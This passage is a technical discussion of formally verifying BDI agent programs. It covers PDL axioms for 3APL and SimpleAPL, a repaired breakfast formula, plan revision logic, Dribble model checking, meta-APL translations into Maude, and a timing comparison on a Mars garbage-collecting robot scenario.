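The authors prove the result for (i) and say that the other proofs are similar. But under (as) and (am), interleaving can delay the closing action eᵢ, and until it runs, startᵢ still marks the finished plan as in progress. Rule i may then be inapplicable in the model, so another plan can take a step when the real agent would have to apply rule i again. The models can therefore contain runs that the agent never makes, and Theorems 7 and 8 need a more careful treatment of eᵢ. The breakfast program avoids this problem because neither of its rules can fire twice.

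### Checking the breakfast formula

The paper's main example is a formula that is supposed to show that the agent achieves both goals under (am). With "init" for "all flags are false", it reads:

init ∧ B`home` ∧ B`raining` ∧ G`breakfast` ∧ G`work` → ⟨[ξ(Λ)]⟩(B`breakfast` ∧ B`work`)

The diamond half is true, since the (am) run in the first table achieves both goals. The box half is false. One part of ξ(Λ) is K₂⁺, which includes the run that has breakfast and stops, and the (am) axioms allow every step of it:

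| Step | Why the axioms allow it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| δ₂ | A26: the conditions of r2 hold, and no plan is waiting for its turn | start₂ is true |
| `eat` | A19: the agent is at home, and plan 2 has not taken its turn | the agent believes `breakfast` and drops that goal; step₂ is true |
| e₂ | A4: this is always possible | all flags are false; the agent is at home and still has the goal `work` |

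The run ends with B`work` false, so the formula as printed is false. The real agent would go on to apply r1, but ξ(Λ), like vac⁺, also describes runs that stop between plans. All four strategies allow this run, so the formula is false under each of them and cannot distinguish (am) from the other three.

Alechina and colleagues support the formula with four instances of axioms, all for runs that start with r1. They show that the agent checks for rain and then cannot take its umbrella until it has applied r2. That reasoning is correct, but it doesn't cover the counterexample, which starts with r2.

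One can repair the formula by considering only runs after which the agent has nothing left to do. Let "done" mean that no plan is in progress and no rule can fire, that is, ¬start₁ ∧ ¬start₂ ∧ ¬C₁ ∧ ¬C₂. With the same initial conditions as before, the box formula becomes:

init ∧ B`home` ∧ B`raining` ∧ G`breakfast` ∧ G`work` → [ξ(Λ)](done → (B`breakfast` ∧ B`work`))

A short check by hand confirms that this is true under (am). Because it is raining, the first plan must take the umbrella branch. Leaving out the closing actions, there are 15 ways to merge the four steps δ₁, `rain?`, `umbrella`, `walk` with the two steps δ₂, `eat`. The (am) axioms allow three of them:

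1. δ₁, `rain?`, δ₂, `umbrella`, `eat`, `walk`
2. δ₁, `rain?`, δ₂, `eat`, `umbrella`, `walk`
3. δ₂, `eat`, δ₁, `rain?`, `umbrella`, `walk`

All three achieve both goals, regardless of when the agent performs the closing actions. The first plan cannot finish alone, because the agent must apply r2 before it can take the umbrella. The second plan can finish alone, but r1 is then still applicable, so "done" is false. These cases cover every possible run.

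The repaired formula is false under (i), (ni) and (as), because each failing run in the first table ends with "done" true and no breakfast. The paper's informal claim is therefore correct, and the repaired formula expresses it.

### The cost of verification

According to the deliberation paper, the verification problem is decidable but triple exponential in the size of the program. If n is that size, the time needed may grow like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)), which is a 78-digit number when n = 3.

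The first exponential comes from the naive method of generating frame axioms, which needs an instance for every possible state of the agent.

The other two come from PDL with interleaving. In *The Complexity of PDL with Interleaving*, Mayer and Stockmeyer (1994) derive an upper bound by converting each interleaved program into a finite automaton whose states must record the position in every plan at once. Ten plans with five positions each give 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations. Deciding whether a PDL formula is satisfiable can then take time exponential in the size of this automaton. They also prove that the worst case requires double exponential time, even if interleaving occurs only at the outermost level of each program.

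The calculation in the deliberation paper treats the size of ξ(Λ) as linear in the size of the program. But with n rules, ξ(Λ) as written is a union over 2ⁿ − 1 sets of rules, so 3 sets for two rules and 1,023 for ten. The shorter expression K₁* ‖ … ‖ Kₙ* contains each block once and describes the same runs, plus the empty run, in which nothing happens. The empty run causes no problem in the repaired formula because the agent is not "done" at the start.

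The method also needs only double exponential time, not triple. The axioms contain no interleaving, so only ξ(Λ) has to become an automaton. The axioms and the automaton are then each exponentially large, and PDL adds a second exponential. For a question like the one about breakfast, one could instead explore the agent's configurations directly. This takes single exponential time, because the number of configurations is at most exponential in the size of the program. The extra time comes from using a general theorem prover.

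In the book chapter, Alechina and colleagues say that a PDL prover would have to be adapted to accept the interleaving operator. The alternative is to rewrite the expression without the operator, which can make the formula doubly exponentially longer. In the deliberation paper, they say that software could do this rewriting and pass the result to PDL-TABLEAU, but they report no such proof for the breakfast agent.

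None of this is necessary for the non-interleaved strategy. According to the 2008 paper, ξ(Λ) then reduces to an ordinary loop that runs one block at a time, which existing provers can handle if the plans are simple enough. The difficulty arises when an agent has several plans in progress, which is also when the order of its steps is hardest to check by hand.

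## Handling plans that change and programs in other languages

The logics described so far fix an agent's plans in advance. If the agent cannot carry out a step, it either gets stuck or discards the plan. A 3APL agent can also replace the plan by applying a plan revision rule. A PDL expression that translates each plan in one fixed way therefore leaves out some of what the agent can do.

Alechina gave this example of a plan revision rule in the 2012 talk:

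```
charge <- room1 | {slowR; charge}
```

The rule applies when the robot believes it is in room 1 and cannot execute its remaining plan, `charge`. The robot then adopts `slowR; charge`, where `slowR` is a slow but reliable way of moving right. This situation can arise because actions in the talk may have more than one possible result, and `moveR` either takes the robot to room 2 or has no effect.

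Under the earlier specification of `charge`, the robot could recharge in room 1, so it would never need the rule. The trace below therefore assumes that `charge` also requires `room2`.

### A logic with an operator for plans

Alechina and colleagues published their logic for such programs in 2011, and Alechina calls it PDL-3APL in the talk. It adds two kinds of formula to those about beliefs and goals:

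- Pκπ is true when the agent's current plan is π and it adopted π for the goal κ. Pε is true when the agent has no plan.
- x is true in exceptional states, such as the state after a failed step.

The marker x works much like the fail flags in the deliberation paper. While x is true, the remaining steps of a failed plan run without effect. An ordinary PDL test would block such a run, so the logic treats a test of φ as an action, t(φ), which can also run without effect. If an action achieves κ before the plan is finished, the agent drops the rest of the plan and x also becomes true, so the remaining steps do nothing.

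Four of the axioms describe failure and revision. In them, ψ stands for whatever stays the same, α for an action, and u for any action, test or abstract plan. Revision rule j replaces the plan πⱼ with π′ⱼ if the belief condition βⱼ holds, and δpⱼ stands for applying that rule.

- **BA5:** ¬x ∧ Pκ(α; π) ∧ ¬pre₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬preₖ ∧ ψ → ⟨[α]⟩(x ∧ ψ). If the next action cannot run, attempting it makes x true and changes nothing else.
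- **BA8:** x ∧ ψ → ⟨[u]⟩ψ. In an exceptional state, u has no effect.
- **PR1:** x ∧ Pκπⱼ ∧ βⱼ ∧ ψ → ⟨[δpⱼ]⟩(¬x ∧ Pκπ′ⱼ ∧ ψ). If the rule's conditions hold in an exceptional state, applying it replaces the plan and makes x false.
- **PR2:** ¬x ∨ ¬Pκπⱼ ∨ ¬βⱼ → [δpⱼ]⊥. Otherwise, the agent cannot apply the rule.

Suppose the robot is in room 1 with an empty battery and no plan. Let δr stand for applying the recharging rule and δp for applying the revision rule.

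| Step | Why the axioms allow it | Plan afterwards | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| δr | PG1: the robot has no plan and its battery is empty | `if room2 then {charge} else {moveR; charge}` | false |
| t(¬`room2`) | CP2: the robot is not in room 2 | `moveR; charge` | false |
| `moveR` | BA1: having no effect is a possible result | `charge` | false |
| `charge` | BA5: the robot is still in room 1 | `charge` | true |
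| δp | PR1: the robot is in room 1 and its plan is `charge` | `slowR; charge` | false |
| `slowR` | BA1: the robot moves to room 2 | `charge` | false |
| `charge` | BA1: the battery is now charged | none | false |

The recharging rule has no goal, so κ has to be a placeholder that the robot never believes it has achieved. An empty condition would count as achieved immediately, and the robot would drop its plan right after `moveR`.

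### What the theorem covers

The translation of a program R treats both kinds of rule alike:

tr(R) = ((δr₁; π₁) ∪ (δr₂; π₂) ∪ … ∪ (δp₁; π′₁) ∪ (δp₂; π′₂) ∪ …)⁺

Each block applies a rule and then runs the plan on the rule's right-hand side. The run in the table has two blocks, and the second begins at δp. According to the theorem in Alechina's talk, tr(R) picks out exactly the paths in a model that correspond to an execution of the program. Verification then works as before, with tr(R) in place of vac⁺ or ξ(Λ).

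Consider a program with just these two rules. The formula [tr(R)]B`battery` is false in the initial state, because tr(R) includes the run that stops after the first block, when the robot has failed to recharge. The plan operator makes a more useful property available:

[tr(R)](Pκ(`charge`) → ⟨tr(R)⟩B`battery`)

This means that whenever a block ends with the robot still holding the plan `charge`, the robot can go on to recharge. The formula is true for this program but becomes false if the programmer deletes the revision rule.

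A 3APL agent uses revision rules to expand abstract plans, much as an ordinary program calls a procedure. In the talk's operational semantics, the agent replaces the name of the abstract plan and keeps the steps that follow it. PR1 and the corresponding condition on models replace the whole plan, so they match the operational semantics only when nothing follows the abstract plan.

PDL-3APL covers a single agent with a single plan. Alechina pointed out that an agent with plans `a; b; c` and `d; e; f` will clearly do `a` or `d` next, and that the possible next actions are more complicated but still well defined for plans in general. An extension to several plans would need more than one x, since one plan can fail while another continues. The deliberation paper has a separate fail flag for each plan, but no revision rules.

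The logic also requires the programmer to write every possible revision in advance. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), a position paper, proposes using an automated planner to patch plans whose actions no longer work, then verifying the patched plans. *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (2019) describes how plan replacement was implemented in the agent language Gwendolen and includes an experiment in a Mars rover scenario. In both cases, the new plan does not exist when the developer first verifies the program, so the original proof cannot cover it.

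PDL-3APL can be used to derive what follows from the programmer's rules, but not to judge whether the resulting revisions are sensible. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis from Nottingham, models rational revision using constraints and preferences on the possible future executions of an agent's plans.

### Model checking Dribble agents

Two years before the PDL-3APL paper, Doan, Logan and Alechina applied model checking to plan revision in *Verifying Dribble Agents*, published in the workshop notes *Declarative Agent Languages and Technologies*, edited by Baldoni, Bentahar and colleagues (2009). Dribble is a small BDI language in which a revision rule can apply even when the next step is executable, so an agent can drop steps that have become unnecessary as well as repair a failed plan.

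Their logic adds operators for beliefs, goals and the current plan to the temporal logic CTL, which describes the branching futures of a system. They proved that its axioms are sound and complete and that its models match the runs of a Dribble program. They set a maximum length for plans to keep the number of states finite. They then encoded the agent for the model checker MOCHA, with true-or-false variables for beliefs and goals and an array for the remaining steps of the plan.

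The example property is AF(Bc₁ ∧ Bc₂), which means that on every run the robot eventually believes both rooms are clean. This is stronger than the PDL formulas about the vacuum cleaner because it also rules out runs that get stuck or go on forever without success.

The program printed in the paper does not satisfy this property. Its revision rule inserts a move to room 2 before `charge`, but none of its plans contains `charge`. After cleaning one room, the robot moves to the other with an empty battery and gets stuck. The earlier SimpleAPL program satisfies the property because it has a rule for recharging and checks the battery before adopting a cleaning plan. The paper reports no output or running time from MOCHA for the example.

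### Putting the deliberation strategy in the program

In a 2014 paper, Doan and colleagues translate programs from different agent languages into one language, meta-APL, and verify the translated programs. This avoids developing a separate logic and encoding for each language. The approach also works for heterogeneous systems, whose agents use different languages.

In the doctoral thesis *Meta-APL*, Doan (2013) explains the motivation for the language. Most BDI languages let a programmer specify which plans suit a situation, but offer little control over which of them the agent adopts and which it advances next. In Jason, a popular BDI language, changing how those choices are made mostly means rewriting functions in the interpreter's language, so someone who then reads only the agent program cannot tell how it will run.

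A meta-APL program contains two kinds of rule. Object rules propose plans, as planning goal rules do in SimpleAPL. Meta-rules can inspect and change the agent's beliefs, goals and plans, including how much of each plan remains. In each cycle, the agent senses its environment, applies its sets of rules in order, and executes one step of every plan the rules have scheduled.

For example, the translation of 3APL includes this meta-rule:

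```
not scheduled(_), intention(i), not failed(i) -> schedule(i)
```

If no plan has been scheduled in this cycle, the rule schedules one adopted plan that has not failed. Together with a rule that adopts at most one new plan per cycle, this is close to the "alternating, single action" (as) strategy. If the programmer deletes `not scheduled(_)`, the rule schedules every adopted plan that has not failed, which is close to the "alternating, multi-action" (am) strategy. In the PDL work, a change like this required a new set of axioms.

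### Proving that the translations are correct

Doan and colleagues prove that every Jason program and every 3APL program is weakly bisimilar to its translation. This means that the original and the translation can match each other's external actions throughout a run while having the same observable properties. Weak bisimilarity ignores internal steps, since two languages may need different numbers of them to do the same thing. For 3APL, the observable properties are the agent's beliefs, goals and unfinished plans, which are compared at a fixed point in each cycle.

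To simplify the proofs, the authors first show that a suitable matching of whole cycles is enough. A Jason agent makes at most three choices per cycle: an event to respond to, a plan to adopt and a plan to advance. A 3APL agent chooses a planning goal rule, a plan revision rule and a plan to advance. The translated agents make corresponding choices, so the proofs pair cycles with the same choices.

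The rules printed for 3APL would still miss the `slowR` example, because the meta-rule for revision checks for the plan as originally adopted, `moveR; charge`, whereas the revision rule applies to the remaining step, `charge`. The correction is simple, since Meta-APL has a separate query for the remainder of a plan.

For verification, Alechina and her co-authors encode meta-APL in Maude, a language whose programs consist of equations and rules for rewriting expressions. An agent's configuration becomes an expression, and each rule of the operational semantics becomes a rewriting rule. The encoding has about 60 equations and 15 rules, in roughly 300 lines. Maude's model checker then explores the reachable configurations and checks properties in linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along each run. The model checker can handle variables and structured data as long as the number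 of reachable configurations is finite.

Researchers had already used Maude for languages similar to SimpleAPL, as Alechina and colleagues mention in the 2010 chapter. The 2014 paper adds a common language, meta-APL, and translations into it that are proved correct. The bisimulation theorems do not cover the last step, from meta-APL to Maude, so a mistake in those 300 lines could still affect the results.

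### The Mars experiment

The main alternative to this approach was the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a collection of Java classes for building interpreters. A developer uses these classes to reimplement an agent language, and a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) explores the possible runs of the resulting interpreter. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for ordinary Java programs, so that it can check properties about beliefs, goals and intentions. To save time, it checks the agent's state only after each complete reasoning cycle.

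Doan and colleagues tested their method on a scenario in which two robots clear garbage from Mars. Robot r1 searches a grid for two pieces of garbage and brings each one to robot r2, which incinerates it. Both robots originally ran Jason programs. The researchers replaced r2's program with an equivalent one in 3APL, translated both programs into meta-APL, and checked six properties from earlier work on the scenario, all of which held.

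They compared running times for one property, about r1's intention to continue checking and its belief that it is checking the grid:

| Method | Garbage at random positions | Garbage at fixed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Jason encoded for the model checker SPIN | 65.8 seconds | 5.25 seconds |
| Jason interpreter checked with JPF | over 18 hours | 76.3 seconds |
| Meta-APL in Maude | 362 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

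For AIL, they quote 9 hours from a paper by Dennis and co-authors, which used a variant of the scenario with both robots' programs translated into Gwendolen. If that variant also placed the garbage at random, Maude was about 90 times faster than AIL. With random positions, SPIN was more than five times faster than Maude, but its encoding works only for Jason.

Doan and colleagues took all the times for the rival tools from earlier publications and did not rerun the tools, so the programs and probably the computers were different. A faster computer alone is unlikely to account for a factor of 90, but the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from meta-APL. They suggest that AIL may be slower because it works at a lower level of abstraction, and they call their results preliminary.

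They also note that nobody had proved the AIL translations correct, which the tool's own developers described as a significant task. An advantage of AIL is that a developer can run the same interpreter that the model checker examines. A proof about a Jason program's translation into meta-APL relies instead on Jason's published semantics, and the software that runs the agent may depart from them.

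### Choosing between proof and model checking

Alechina and colleagues turned to theorem proving in 2010 because PDL lacked a model checker. That lack matters less if one can state the property in temporal logic, which has good model checkers. Temporal logic also makes it easier to describe what happens in the middle of a plan.

The other consideration is the range of situations a result has to cover. In 2012, Alechina saw this as the advantage of theorem proving. A proof of φ → [ρ]ψ covers every initial state that satisfies φ, while a model checker has to explore the runs from each initial state. In the Mars scenario, allowing the garbage to start anywhere increased Maude's time from 1.8 to 362 seconds. If the grid had no size limit, there would be infinitely many configurations, and neither this method nor the naive encoding of frame axioms would apply.

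Model checking is more practical than theorem proving for a finite program with known starting conditions. It is automatic, and when a property fails, a tool such as JPF reports the steps that led to the failure. Theorem proving is worth the extra work when the domain has no fixed size or the aim is to prove something about every program in a language.

Alechina had a more general criticism of the verification tools available in 2012. They treated beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary data structures, no different from lists of strings, and made no use of the logical connections between them. Alechina suggested that something more like Maude might be better. Meta-APL goes part of the way, since its rules can refer to beliefs, goals and plans directly. But the principle that an agent never pursues what it already believes, an axiom in the PDL work, becomes a clean-up rule in the translation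 of 3APL:

```
goal(g), belief(g) -> delete-atom(goal(g))
```

For Alechina, the most interesting logical challenge was explaining what it means for an agent to have committed to a set of intentions. A later system, Agent Dynamic Logic, addresses part of this. Its formula do(π) means that the agent is executing the program π, and its axioms derive the agent's possible next actions from π. The logic distinguishes successful actions from failed attempts, and defines intentions in terms of programs that the agent will execute successfully. However, do(π) describes the agent's behaviour with a single program, which leaves open how several separate intentions combine.

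### Verification tools in 2026

Theorem proving for BDI programs is still mainly a research subject. *On using theorem proving for cognitive agent-oriented programming* describes the existing logics for verifying such agents as extensive but mostly theoretical, and argues that theorem proving can supplement current verification methods. Jensen (2021), in *Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent*, cites the SimpleAPL proofs as related work and aims to verify an agent written in GOAL, the language for which Hindriks designed a verification logic. Some of the results about GOAL also have machine-checked proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Mendez and Kampik examine the use of such tools in *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-agent Systems?*, which *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites.

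AJPF, by contrast, is an established tool. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives it as an example of how to verify the decisions of a BDI agent, in this case one written in Gwendolen. AJPF checks the program the agent will actually run, and does so in advance, so it does not slow the agent down. A typical property to check is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

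These properties are deliberately about beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) recommends replacing "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". A model checker then only has to examine the agent's finite choices, not their typically infinite effects in the real world. As with the vacuum cleaner, the agent's beliefs may still be wrong.
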